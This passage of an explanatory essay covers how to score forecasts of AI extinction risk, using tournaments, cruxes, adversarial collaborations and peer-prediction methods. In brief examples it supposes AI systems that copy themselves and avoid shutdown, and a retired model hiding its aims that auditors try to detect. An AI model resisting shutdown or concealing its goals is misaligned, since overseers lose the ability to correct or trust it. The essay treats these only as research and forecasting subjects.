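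A government can also ask an expert which policy to choose and pay according to the outcome. This needs no lottery, and it works even for extinction, because an expert who gets $1,000 if humanity survives and nothing otherwise should recommend the safest policy. But the payment may add little incentive, since the expert presumably wants to survive anyway, and the recommendation doesn't reveal how large the risk is.

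### Forecasts that change what they predict

A single published forecast can influence events, just as a comparison of policies can. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising COVID-19 cases that leads to social distancing, which keeps cases low.

Sometimes no forecast can be correct. Suppose a government will pause AI development if the published risk is above 8%, whatever other evidence it has. If forecasters publish 9.6%, the government pauses and the risk falls to 6.8%. If they publish 6.8%, it doesn't pause and the risk is 9.6%.

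A more gradual response can solve that problem but create another. Suppose the chance of a pause rises steadily from zero at a published risk of 5% to certainty at 10%. A forecast of about 8% is then correct, because it leads to a pause 59% of the time, which makes the actual risk about 8%. Its expected Brier score is 0.073. But a forecaster who publishes 10% makes a pause certain and can expect a score of 0.064, because the lower risk of 6.8% is easier to predict. A proper scoring rule therefore rewards exaggeration here. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule gives people a reason to be honest under every possible response to their forecasts.

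One recommendation is to make forecasts conditional on how people respond to them, as climate scientists do when they predict temperatures under different levels of pollution. A correct forecast then always exists, provided that publishing it affects the outcome only through the response named in the condition. This is a strong requirement for AI, because a frightening forecast might fail to bring about a pause but still lead companies to spend more on safety, or to race against a rival they now think is about to succeed.

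Confounding is a problem here too. Suppose forecasters publish the honest 20% and 4% from the first example, and the resulting alarm raises the chance of a pause in the safe world from 10% to 50%. Pauses are now weaker evidence of danger, so the correct forecast for a world with a pause falls from 20% to 9%. Publishing the forecasts made them wrong, even though the effect of a pause hasn't changed.

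Boeken and colleagues also propose a different score. If the true probability is $p$ and the forecast is $f$, the expected Brier score is

$$(f-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The second term measures how unpredictable the event is, and forecasters can reduce it by steering people toward a predictable outcome. The new score removes it by estimating only the first term. If an event happens in a fraction $\hat p$ of $n$ cases with the same policy, the estimate is

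$$(\hat p - f)^2 - \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}.$$

This works for policies that hospitals or cities try many times, but it needs at least two outcomes for each policy. We will see at most one outcome of a global AI pause, and when $n=1$ the last term is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

### Warnings that people act on

Suppose a respected panel publishes a 10% chance of human extinction from AI by 2036, governments respond with strict regulation, and humanity still exists in 2036. If the panel's forecast was meant to account for the effects of publishing it, its Brier score is 0.01, which is worse than the 0 that a forecast of 0% would have received.

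More likely, the panel was warning about what would happen if governments did nothing. Nobody can score that forecast because governments did act, and a bet conditional on their doing nothing would be called off and everyone's money returned. Similarly, people still argue about whether the Year 2000 computer bug was a false alarm or a problem that programmers fixed in time.

Forecasters can avoid influencing events by keeping their forecasts sealed until the deadline, but then no government can use them. They can also forecast only events that would happen too soon for anyone to respond. Boeken and colleagues mention a study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland that did this by asking only for short-term forecasts. The second method can't be used for a warning about extinction, which is supposed to leave time for a response.

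Publicity makes the problem worse. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that prediction markets gain social authority before their prices become reliable, and that people then use those prices to coordinate their actions. A forecast of extinction could therefore change policy long before anyone knew whether the forecasters were accurate, and the policy change could destroy the evidence needed to find out. An outcome-based score can't reward a warning for being right if the warning prevented the outcome, so any reward has to be based on something else, such as other forecasters' judgments, which researchers used to score forecasts about COVID-19 policies.

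## Judging long-range credences by near-term questions

Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, but many questions about AI resolve within a few years. If someone answers these well, that might be a reason to trust their long-range credences. Some near-term events might also be so closely connected to a long-range claim that learning whether they happen would change people's minds about it. Both approaches require knowing how the near future is related to the distant one, which is hard to check.

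### Do accurate forecasters agree about extinction?

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk collected forecasts from 169 people on 172 questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) summarizes the results. Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be luck. Educated members of the public scored much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

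Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change algorithm but not the trend algorithm. The algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change algorithm's success on these questions is no evidence that the risk of extinction is low, even though the algorithm would put that risk at zero.

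The two groups differed more on AI. Four of the resolved questions were about three tests of language models (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
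| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** | |

A single surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, probably explains most of the four results. If so, the evidence favors the experts' view of AI progress by roughly 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that is valid only if the results are independent.

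Experts made the larger errors on climate technology. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for hydrogen.

The institute also compared forecasters' short-range accuracy with their estimates of long-range risks, including extinction. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The more accurate forecasters didn't consistently give higher or lower estimates, so a policymaker can't settle the dispute about AI by asking what the best short-range forecasters believe.

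This null result is fairly good evidence against a strong correlation. If there were no real relationship, a sample of 169 people would usually give a correlation within 0.15 of zero. But luck could hide a weak or moderate relationship. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in people's scores on 38 questions, a correlation of 0.3 between true skill and belief in extinction would appear as about 0.15. The questions also covered subjects as different as carbon capture and nuclear weapons, so a person's overall score may be a poor measure of their understanding of AI.

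The institute could compare short-range accuracy only with long-range *beliefs*, because nobody knows who is right about extinction. Even if all the best forecasters had agreed on 5%, they might have shared a mistake. A correlation of zero between the two doesn't show that short-range skill is useless over longer periods, since two skilled forecasters could disagree about 2100 because the available evidence is weak.

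### How accuracy changes over time

Most research on forecasting skill concerns questions that close within two years. In a six-year online competition that compared superforecasters with other participants, the average question was open for 214 days. A forecast made in 2022 about extinction by 2100 covers a period more than a hundred times as long.

In 2023, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues published one of the few studies of longer forecasts. It used predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about slow-moving political changes up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. On some kinds of question, experts' 25-year forecasts were still more accurate than extrapolations from base rates, though much less accurate than their forecasts for two years or less.

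This is encouraging, but it doesn't transfer easily to AI. The specialists could learn from past cases of countries acquiring nuclear weapons, while forecasters have no comparable cases of civilizations building smarter-than-human machines.

Long-range questions can also look easier than they are. Someone who gives a rare event a 1% chance will usually get an excellent Brier score, whether the question is open for a month or for 25 years. To find out how quickly skill declines over longer time horizons, researchers need to compare forecasters' scores with the score a sensible base rate would get, not just compare scores on short and long questions.

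More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favor the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favor the superforecasters' by only about 1.09 to 1, which would do little to settle which group understands AI better.

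### Measuring a crux

A *crux* is a near-term question whose answer would change someone's credence in a long-range claim. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to an AI catastrophe by 2100. They also see a 30% chance that, by 2030, an AI system will copy itself to other computers and avoid being shut down, in which case they would raise their credence to 30%. If $x$ is their credence if this doesn't happen, the two possibilities must average out to the original 20%:

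$$0.3 \times 0.30 + 0.7 \times x = 0.20,$$

so $x$ is about 15.7%.

Answering this question would leave most of the person's uncertainty in place, even though the question seems important because the answer would raise their credence by ten percentage points or lower it by about four. With a 20% credence, their expected Brier score is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. Once they know the answer, it will be 0.21 if their credence rises or 0.132 if it falls, with a probability-weighted average of about 0.156. The answer therefore reduces their expected score by less than 3%, whereas knowing whether the catastrophe will happen would reduce it to zero.

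Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, use a similar measure based on the log score, so that changes between very small probabilities count for more. For a crux $C$ and a long-range claim $U$, they define its *value of information* as

$$P(C)\,D\big(P(U \mid C), P(U)\big) + P(\text{not } C)\,D\big(P(U \mid \text{not } C), P(U)\big),$$

where

$$D(p,q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

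$D(p,q)$ is how much someone whose updated credence is $p$ expects to gain in log score by reporting $p$ instead of their old credence $q$. In the example, the crux's value of information is about 0.0127. Knowing the truth about $U$ would be worth 0.500, so the crux provides about 2.5% of the maximum.

The researchers ask for three of the probabilities and calculate the fourth. In *adversarial-collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's collection of data and code from the study, one participant put the risk from AI at 3% and the chance of certain severe cyberattacks by 2030 at 15%. The participant's estimate of the risk would still be 3% if the attacks happened, so the question has no value as a crux for this person, however important cyberattacks are for other reasons.

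The averaging rule also limits the chance a sceptic can give to a large upward revision. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to ever raising that estimate to 1%. One participant realized that events in the next seven years had about a 50% chance of changing their forecast, almost certainly upwards. This suggested that the forecast was already too low, so they planned to multiply it by ten.

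### Two groups that barely moved

Rosenberg and colleagues used cruxes in an *adversarial collaboration*, a joint project by people who disagree. They recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Participants spent eight weeks in 2023 reading, discussing and forecasting. The median concerned participant worked on the project for 31 hours and the median sceptic for 80.

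Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even this small convergence wasn't entirely due to argument, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said that policymakers and the public had started to take the risk more seriously.

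The groups understood each other fairly well, and each could summarize the other's main arguments. Other adversarial collaborations often end without agreement too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being deactivated outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated its effect on each of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The pair in the middle, under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael, gave these estimates:

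| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe, not knowing the answer | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if METR doesn't find them | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The researchers combine the two estimates of the crux's probability into one, about 22%, by taking the geometric mean of the odds. The expected gap is then about 21.7 points, one point smaller than before. Their own measure of disagreement, which again uses log scores, falls by 5.35%.

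The gap between Blake and Yael is expected to shrink only because METR probably won't find the abilities, which would make Yael less worried. If METR does find them, Blake and Yael will disagree more than before.

Yael shouldn't expect even this much agreement. With Yael's 31.5% estimate of the chance that METR finds the abilities, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because coherent people can't expect their own credence to fall on average and Blake's credence hardly changes. With Blake's 15% estimate, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points. The expected convergence therefore comes entirely from Blake's lower estimate.

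An outsider could learn more from the same event. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. If it happened, an outsider who had trusted both groups equally would have reason to trust the concerned group much more, and might raise their estimate of the risk from about 12% to 24%. If it didn't happen, their estimate would fall to about 10%. Both updates assume that whoever forecasts METR's findings better is also better at forecasting catastrophe. People make the same assumption when they trust a superforecaster's view of extinction.

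Better forecasts about the next few years might not settle the disagreement. Both groups thought it very likely that, by 2100, AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important cognitive work, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. They disagreed much more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

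### When people disagree about what an event means

A crux can fail because people imagine different events when they read it. Suppose two people consider whether an AI system will resist being shut down. They agree that their estimate of the risk should double if an AI system resists a government's attempt to shut it down, and stay the same if a chatbot ignores a stop command in a laboratory test. But the more worried of the two thinks 60% of the ways the question could resolve as true are serious, while the sceptic thinks 2% are.

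If the question resolves as true, the worried person expects to raise their credence from 20% to 32%, and the sceptic expects to raise theirs from 0.1% to 0.102%. They seem to disagree about how dangerous resistance would be, but they would react to it in the same way. The question would also resolve as true if a chatbot merely ignored a command in a test, and neither person would learn anything about the risk from that.

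People may also know what happened and still disagree about what it shows. Rosenberg and colleagues asked 22 participants how their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten would raise their estimates, eight would lower them and four wouldn't change them. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, and others that dangerous AI was close. Learning whether such growth occurred could therefore widen their disagreement.

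The groups also disagreed about which experts' opinions were informative. For the concerned group, the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. The median sceptic wouldn't change their own estimate at all in response. Sceptics cared more about whether superforecasters would become worried. Each group expected its own experts to change their minds only for good reasons, but had less confidence in the other group's experts.

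Answers to these conditional questions can also be unstable. In one question, the condition was that AI would kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. When participants spent about ten minutes on it, the concerned group's median estimate of the long-range risk rose to 37% under this condition. When they spent about an hour, their median was 17%, lower than their estimate without the condition. Some may have decided that disasters on this scale would lead governments to act in time. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

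### Finding better questions

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to find better cruxes. Interviewees gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change it substantially. They usually built a *conditional tree*, in which one event by an early date leads to a second by a later date, and so on, and updated their probability of extinction at each step. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions.

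Eight superforecasters then rated some of these questions alongside ten popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. Among questions resolving in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms. The best interview question regardless of resolution date, about AI causing large numbers of deaths without an effective response by 2050, provided 6.3% of the maximum value of information. The best platform question, about OpenAI solving the problem of aligning superintelligence, provided 0.28%.

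Popular questions are a weak baseline, because people on forecasting platforms often choose questions that interest them for reasons other than informativeness. The superforecasters also made some of their judgments in a minute or less. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that organizers can find much better questions by asking people what would change their minds. *Metaculus' Conditional Trees* (2024) opened four of the most informative questions to the public, together with forecasts of extinction conditional on each, in a series that closes in 2100.

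Even a very good crux leaves part of the forecast unscored. If someone gives a 30% chance to an event by 2030, organizers can score that number in 2030, but they can't score the claim that the event would raise the risk of extinction from 20% to 30%. They can check whether the person changes their credence by the predicted amount, but that tests consistency, and anyone who remembers their earlier answer can pass.

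Rosenberg and colleagues found some evidence that people are bad at predicting what will change their minds. Concerned participants often didn't expect particular AI policies to change their estimates much, yet several lowered their estimates during the project because policymakers were paying more attention to AI. One went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason.

*All forecasting is conditional forecasting* points out that people who disagree often have different models of the world, so a shared list of conditional questions may not capture what they disagree about. It suggests taking the structure of another person's model and filling in your own probabilities.

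### Scoring a forecast as time passes

Another approach is to score the long-range forecast itself, one period at a time. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability that the first AI catastrophe will happen in each year through 2100, and a probability that none will happen by then. If there has been no catastrophe by the end of 2030, organizers can score the forecaster on the total probability given to the years up to that point, without waiting until 2100.

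The log score makes this easy. If $T$ is the year of the catastrophe and $s$ is a year that has already passed without one, then

$$\ln P(T=t) = \ln P(T>s) + \ln P(T=t \mid T>s).$$

Organizers can calculate the first term now. The second is zero or negative, so the first is the best final score the forecaster can still get. The same method works for any total that can only increase, such as the number of people killed in AI accidents by 2050. If a forecaster gave a 40% chance to fewer than 1,000 deaths and the total passes 1,000 in 2032, organizers can give them a partial score of $\ln 0.6$, or about −0.51, that year.

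Partial scores also solve the problem of impatience. For each period, forecasters estimate the probability that a catastrophe will happen in that period, given that none has happened before it. If organizers pay the score for that estimate on a fixed date whether or not a catastrophe happens, discounting reduces the payment for either outcome by the same proportion. Forecasters should therefore report their true credence for each period, even if they care less about later payments.

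But a partial score reveals little about risks that lie further ahead. Here are three possible forecasts and their scores if there is no catastrophe by the end of 2030:

| Forecaster | Chance of catastrophe by the end of 2030 | Chance from 2031 to 2100 | Partial log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 20% | 10% | −0.223 |
| Eli | 1% | 29% | −0.010 |
| Fay | 1% | 1% | −0.010 |

Dev and Eli both see a 30% chance of catastrophe by 2100, but Dev gets a much worse score. Eli gets the same score as Fay, who sees a 2% chance. If organizers stop scoring in 2030, Eli and Fay have no incentive to think carefully about what happens afterwards. If they continue until 2100, the incentives remain proper, but the forecasters may not live to receive most of the scores.

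For extinction, partial scoring has the same fault as an ordinary score, and the best report for every period is zero. Even honest forecasts would be hard to tell apart. After four years of survival, someone who spread a 10% risk of extinction evenly over ten years would be only 0.04 points behind someone who saw no risk, which is very weak evidence for either view.

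## Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

Every score so far depends on some event in the world, even if only another year passing without a catastrophe. *Peer prediction* pays people according to how their reports relate to other people's reports, so organizers could ask about extinction and pay everyone the same day. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 methods for paying people without an outcome and concludes that the evidence for them is still too weak to recommend them for policy. Many of these methods reward honesty under certain assumptions, but most of those assumptions fail for questions about extinction, and honest reports can still be inaccurate.

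### Paying people to agree

The simplest method, *output agreement*, asks two people the same question and pays them if their answers match. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in a 2004 game where two players saw the same picture and scored points for typing the same word. The game collected labels for more than 100 million images. But a player who recognizes a woodcock may just type "bird", because the other player might not know the species. Waggoner and Chen use this example in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (2014) to ask what people can be led to reveal when they are paid for matching answers.

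When a question has two possible answers, paying two people for matching answers rewards honesty if each thinks the other probably saw what they saw. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) states this condition formally. The condition fails for unpopular opinions. If you believe the risk of extinction from AI is above 10% but expect most people to disagree, your expected payment is higher if you say you disagree too.

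Waggoner and Chen prove that agreement payments always have an equilibrium (where nobody gains by changing only their own answer) in which people base their answers on *common knowledge*, meaning information that everyone has, that everyone knows everyone has, and so on. In that equilibrium, a panel on extinction would report the risk suggested by famous papers and public arguments, and leave out whatever an engineer saw inside an AI company last week.

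Players may not even get that far. Suppose an AI model has a 40% chance of being safe, a 35% chance of having a hidden dangerous flaw and a 25% chance of having an obvious one. Ines can tell whether the model is dangerous, but not which flaw it has. Omar can see only the obvious flaw. If he doesn't see it, he thinks the model is 53% likely to be safe and honestly reports "safe".

When Ines finds that the model is dangerous, she thinks there is a 58% chance that the flaw is hidden and Omar will report "safe", so she reports "safe" as well. Omar works this out and reports "safe" even when he sees the obvious flaw. They now always agree on "safe", although the model is dangerous 60% of the time and sometimes both know it. The example is from Waggoner and Chen, with a story added.

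They also prove that no method can guarantee anything better than common knowledge unless it assumes something about what people know and how their information is related. The more ambitious methods all make such assumptions.

### Scoring a prediction of someone else's report

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, designed a method for product reviews that doesn't punish unpopular opinions. Their numerical example also works for AI. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and each researcher finds one piece of evidence about it. The evidence is worrying 55% of the time if AI is dangerous and 15% of the time if it is safe. Everyone knows these numbers, including the organizers. The method has three steps:

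1. Each researcher reports whether their evidence was worrying or reassuring.
2. The organizers use that report to calculate the probability that another researcher, the *reference forecaster*, will report worrying evidence.
3. They compare this probability with what the reference forecaster reports, using a proper scoring rule.

Before anyone looks at the evidence, each researcher has a 35% chance of finding something worrying. For a colleague of someone who found worrying evidence, the probability is 46%, and for a colleague of someone who found reassuring evidence it is 29%. So a researcher with worrying evidence still expects a colleague to be reassured, and would lie if the organizers paid for agreement. With the log score, their expected scores are

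$$\text{honest: } 0.54 \ln 0.54 + 0.46 \ln 0.46 \approx -0.69,$$

$$\text{dishonest: } 0.54 \ln 0.71 + 0.46 \ln 0.29 \approx -0.75.$$

Honesty is better because the organizers allow for how rare worrying evidence is. The organizers do the calculations, but the researcher has to trust them to do so correctly and trust the reference forecaster to be honest.

That second condition is a weakness. If everyone reports reassuring evidence whatever they found, each person scores $\ln 0.71$, or about −0.34, while universal honesty gives an average of −0.63. Nobody can gain by departing from this, even to be honest, so it is an *uninformative equilibrium*. Waggoner and Chen show that such equilibria are almost unavoidable when organizers have no information except people's reports. An obvious answer for everyone to give about extinction, whatever their evidence, would be 5%, which is already very common.

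The organizers also need to know how one researcher's evidence is related to another's. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating this from past reviews, which is reasonable for a website with thousands of film ratings. Nobody has a comparable record for AI risk, which would have to show how worrying the evidence looked in past cases where AI turned out to be dangerous.

### How the truth serum works

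In 2004, the psychologist Dražen Prelec published the *Bayesian truth serum*, which doesn't require organizers to know these probabilities. Everyone answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of people will choose each answer. Someone who chooses answer $k$ receives

$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \alpha \sum_j \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}.$$

Here $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of people who chose answer $k$, $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and $y_j$ is this person's prediction of the share who chose answer $j$. The first term, the *information score*, rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second, the *prediction score*, rewards accurate predictions of other people's answers and has weight $\alpha > 0$.

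Suppose 30% of respondents say that the risk of extinction from AI is above 10%, but everyone predicted that only 20% would say so. The information scores are

$$\ln\frac{0.30}{0.20} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41 \quad\text{for "above 10\%"},$$

$$\ln\frac{0.70}{0.80} \approx -0.13 \quad\text{for the other answer}.$$

The worried minority scores better than the majority because its answer is more common than respondents predicted. Everyone also gets a prediction score of about −0.03 (with $\alpha = 1$) for predicting that 20% would give that answer when 30% did. Someone who had predicted 5% would have received −0.32.

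People expect to score higher by answering honestly because they treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. In the example with two kinds of evidence, researchers with worrying evidence expect 46% of their colleagues to have it too, while the others expect 29%. The worried researchers therefore expect "worrying" to be more common than the average prediction. In a large survey where everyone else is honest, they expect an information score of about 0.15 for telling the truth and −0.19 for lying. Researchers with reassuring evidence expect about 0.04 and −0.34.

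This argument requires a *common prior*, meaning all participants would agree on the probabilities if they had the same information. Without one, a person might hold an opinion and also believe that it is less popular than others think. Suppose Priya thinks the risk is above 10%. She knows that 10% of respondents will say so, but news coverage has led people to predict 15%. She would score −0.41 for answering honestly and 0.06 for saying the risk is not above 10%.

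### Surprisingly popular answers

The same two questions can help organizers choose an answer instead of paying for one. In a 2017 paper in *Nature*, Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed picking the answer whose actual share most exceeds its predicted share. Ask people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and many will say yes because it is a large, famous city. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg will say no, but they will also predict that many others will say yes. "No" is then more popular than predicted, so the method picks it even if most people answered yes.

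The method made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote across 490 questions with known answers, on subjects including state capitals, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* describes projects that ask both kinds of question about chess and political forecasting too.

In the extinction survey, "above 10%" was the surprisingly popular answer, because 30% of respondents chose it and the predicted share was 20%. But this is much weaker evidence than the same result in the Pennsylvania question. People who know that Harrisburg is the capital have a fact that the others lack, and they understand why the others make the mistake. Worried respondents may have no such fact. Their answer might be surprisingly popular only because people rarely admit at work that they are afraid of AI, so their colleagues underestimate how many are.

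Asking directly whether AI will cause extinction by 2100 would help even less. Almost everyone with a credence below 50% would answer "no" and predict that nearly everyone else would do the same. The method requires a question that people answer differently, which for extinction usually means asking for their credences.

### Matching people by their answers

*Choice-matching*, which Jakša Cvitanić and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses a second question to score answers to an unresolvable one. People who give the same answer to the unresolvable question form a group. Each person's score combines their own accuracy on the second question with their group's average accuracy on it. The second question can be about the future. It can also be about the other participants' answers, as *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes.

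For AI, the first question could be whether the risk of extinction is above 10%, and the second could be the crux about whether METR finds self-copying models by the end of 2030. Suppose everyone who answers "above 10%" gives METR's finding a 25% chance and everyone else gives it 1%, the medians from the adversarial collaboration. These are the groups' expected Brier scores:

| A person's own forecast of METR's finding | Expected score of the worried group | Expected score of the sceptical group |
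|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.188 | 0.245 |
| 5% | 0.088 | 0.049 |
| 1% | 0.068 | 0.010 |

Lower is better, so a person who forecasts 25% should join the worried group and one who forecasts 1% should join the sceptics. But someone who believes the danger is high and will come after 2030 might forecast 5%, and would do better by claiming to be a sceptic. The method therefore rewards honesty about extinction only if people's long-range and near-term beliefs match closely, and the previous section gave reasons to doubt that they do.

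A study in Warsaw by Ewa Zawojska and Michał Krawczyk had this problem. They asked residents how much they would pay for new solar panels, then matched them by their answers to decide how much money would go to planting trees. According to Lehmann, only 54% of participants thought willingness to pay for the two was positively correlated, and 25% thought the correlation was negative.

### Comparing answers to many questions

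Organizers can reduce the reward for empty reports by asking many questions. In a method that Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh published in 2013, two people gain a point if they agree on a question, but lose a point if one person's answer to that question matches the other's answer to a different question. If everyone always answers "reassuring", the gains and losses cancel and everyone scores zero.

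In the running example, honest researchers agree on the same question 62.5% of the time. If the questions are independent, their answers to different questions match 54.5% of the time. Honesty therefore earns only 0.08 points on average. Later methods extend this to questions with more than two answers. One by Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck needs about twice as many questions as there are possible answers, so a survey that allowed every whole percentage from 0% to 100% would need about 200 questions.

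Writing 200 similar, independent questions about extinction would be hard. Questions about AI, asteroids and nuclear war are too different, because someone can be well informed about one and ignorant about another. Questions about 200 ways that AI could cause extinction are more alike, but they aren't independent. If AI is either dangerous in all 200 ways or safe in all of them, honest researchers agree as often on different questions as on the same one, and their expected payment is again zero.

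Participants could also coordinate on something irrelevant. If half the questions mention pathogens and everyone answers "worrying" only to those, their answers always match on the same question and match half the time across different questions. They would score 0.5 points, about six times as much as they would by answering honestly. Honest answers are guaranteed to score highest only if participants share no cue except the evidence the organizers want to elicit.

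Another multi-question method pays for agreement but divides the payment by the square root of the answer's frequency, so agreeing on a rare answer is worth more. Lehmann points out that this works badly for probabilities. Two people who answer 8% and 9% get nothing, even though they almost agree.

### Using a stand-in for the truth

*Proxy scoring* treats another estimate as if it were the outcome. Jens Witkowski and colleagues, who developed the idea in 2017, suggested scoring people against the group's average forecast, for example. If $m$ is that average, the score for a report of $q$ is

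$$(q-m)^2,$$

and the best report is whatever the forecaster expects $m$ to be. Someone with a credence of 20% who expects the group to average 5% should therefore report 5%.

Forecasters do best by reporting honestly if they all expect the average to equal their own credence. That expectation can be reasonable for questions like how many jelly beans are in a jar, where people have no reason to think that others will guess too high or too low. It is much less likely for extinction, because worried forecasters think sceptics have missed something important, and sceptics think worried forecasters exaggerate. Organizers can choose a more trustworthy reference, such as the median forecast of a skilled panel, which is the idea behind reciprocal scoring.

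*Surrogate scoring*, developed by Yang Liu, Juntao Wang and Yiling Chen, allows for mistakes in the stand-in. Suppose a judge who sometimes makes mistakes declares a claim true or false. Let $e_1$ be the chance that the judge calls a true claim false and $e_0$ the chance that the judge calls a false claim true. If $S_1$ and $S_0$ are the scores a forecast should get when the claim is true and when it is false, the organizers use

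$$\frac{(1-e_0)S_1 - e_1S_0}{1-e_0-e_1} \quad\text{if the judge decides "true"},$$

$$\frac{(1-e_1)S_0 - e_0S_1}{1-e_0-e_1} \quad\text{if the judge decides "false"}.$$

For example, a forecast of 10% should get a Brier score of 0.81 if the claim is true and 0.01 if it is false. If the judge misses 20% of true claims and wrongly accepts 10% of false ones, the formulas give 1.04 after a "true" verdict and −0.10 after a "false" one. When the claim is true, the average score is $0.8 \times 1.04 - 0.2 \times 0.10$, or about 0.81. When it is false, the average is about 0.01. The judge's mistakes cancel out on average, so a forecaster with a 10% credence should report 10%. Without the correction, their best report would be 17%, the chance that the judge decides "true".

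This could be useful for hidden facts, such as whether a company's retired model had been concealing its aims. Researchers could train models to hide known aims and measure how often auditors detect them, then use the same auditors to judge the retired model. The auditors' error rates might be different for aims that nobody planted, but researchers would at least have an estimate. For extinction, nobody can find out how often a judge would be wrong.

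The stand-in for the unknown outcome can also come from other participants' answers, with error rates estimated from how often those participants agree over many questions. This requires their mistakes to be independent, because participants who share a mistake would agree with each other and so look accurate.

*WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025), short for "wisdom of the most accurate crowd", uses outcomes to choose the stand-in. The method is designed for forecasting competitions, where luck often decides the winner. If an event with a 5% chance happens, someone who forecast 6% gets a very poor Brier score of 0.88. WOMAC instead compares that forecast with the average of the most accurate other forecasters. If their average was 4%, the penalty is only 0.0004.

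WOMAC was tested on a competition with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions, and on a second dataset with 304 forecasters and 58 questions. Forecasters were repeatedly scored on a random selection of questions, and the scores were used to predict their accuracy on ten others. WOMAC scores predicted this accuracy better than ordinary Brier scores in both datasets. Averaging the forecasts of roughly the top 5% of forecasters gave the most accurate reference.

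WOMAC needs some questions to resolve so that it can identify the most accurate forecasters. It may not need every question to resolve, because its formal definition chooses the reference for each question using only the results of the others. Organizers could in principle score a forecast about 2100 once enough near-term questions had resolved. But this assumes that the people who forecast near-term questions best also know most about extinction, and the 2022 tournament provided no evidence of that.

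### What people do when paid this way

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested peer prediction on about 2,000 online workers with a Halloween game. Each group of players visited one of two houses, where each player secretly received either M&M's or gummy bears. One house gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%. Players told a clown which candy they had received, truthfully or not, and the clown paid them according to everyone's reports. They played 20 or 30 rounds without talking to one another, but could see what the others had reported in earlier rounds.

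The researchers tried four payment rules, with about 100 games for each.

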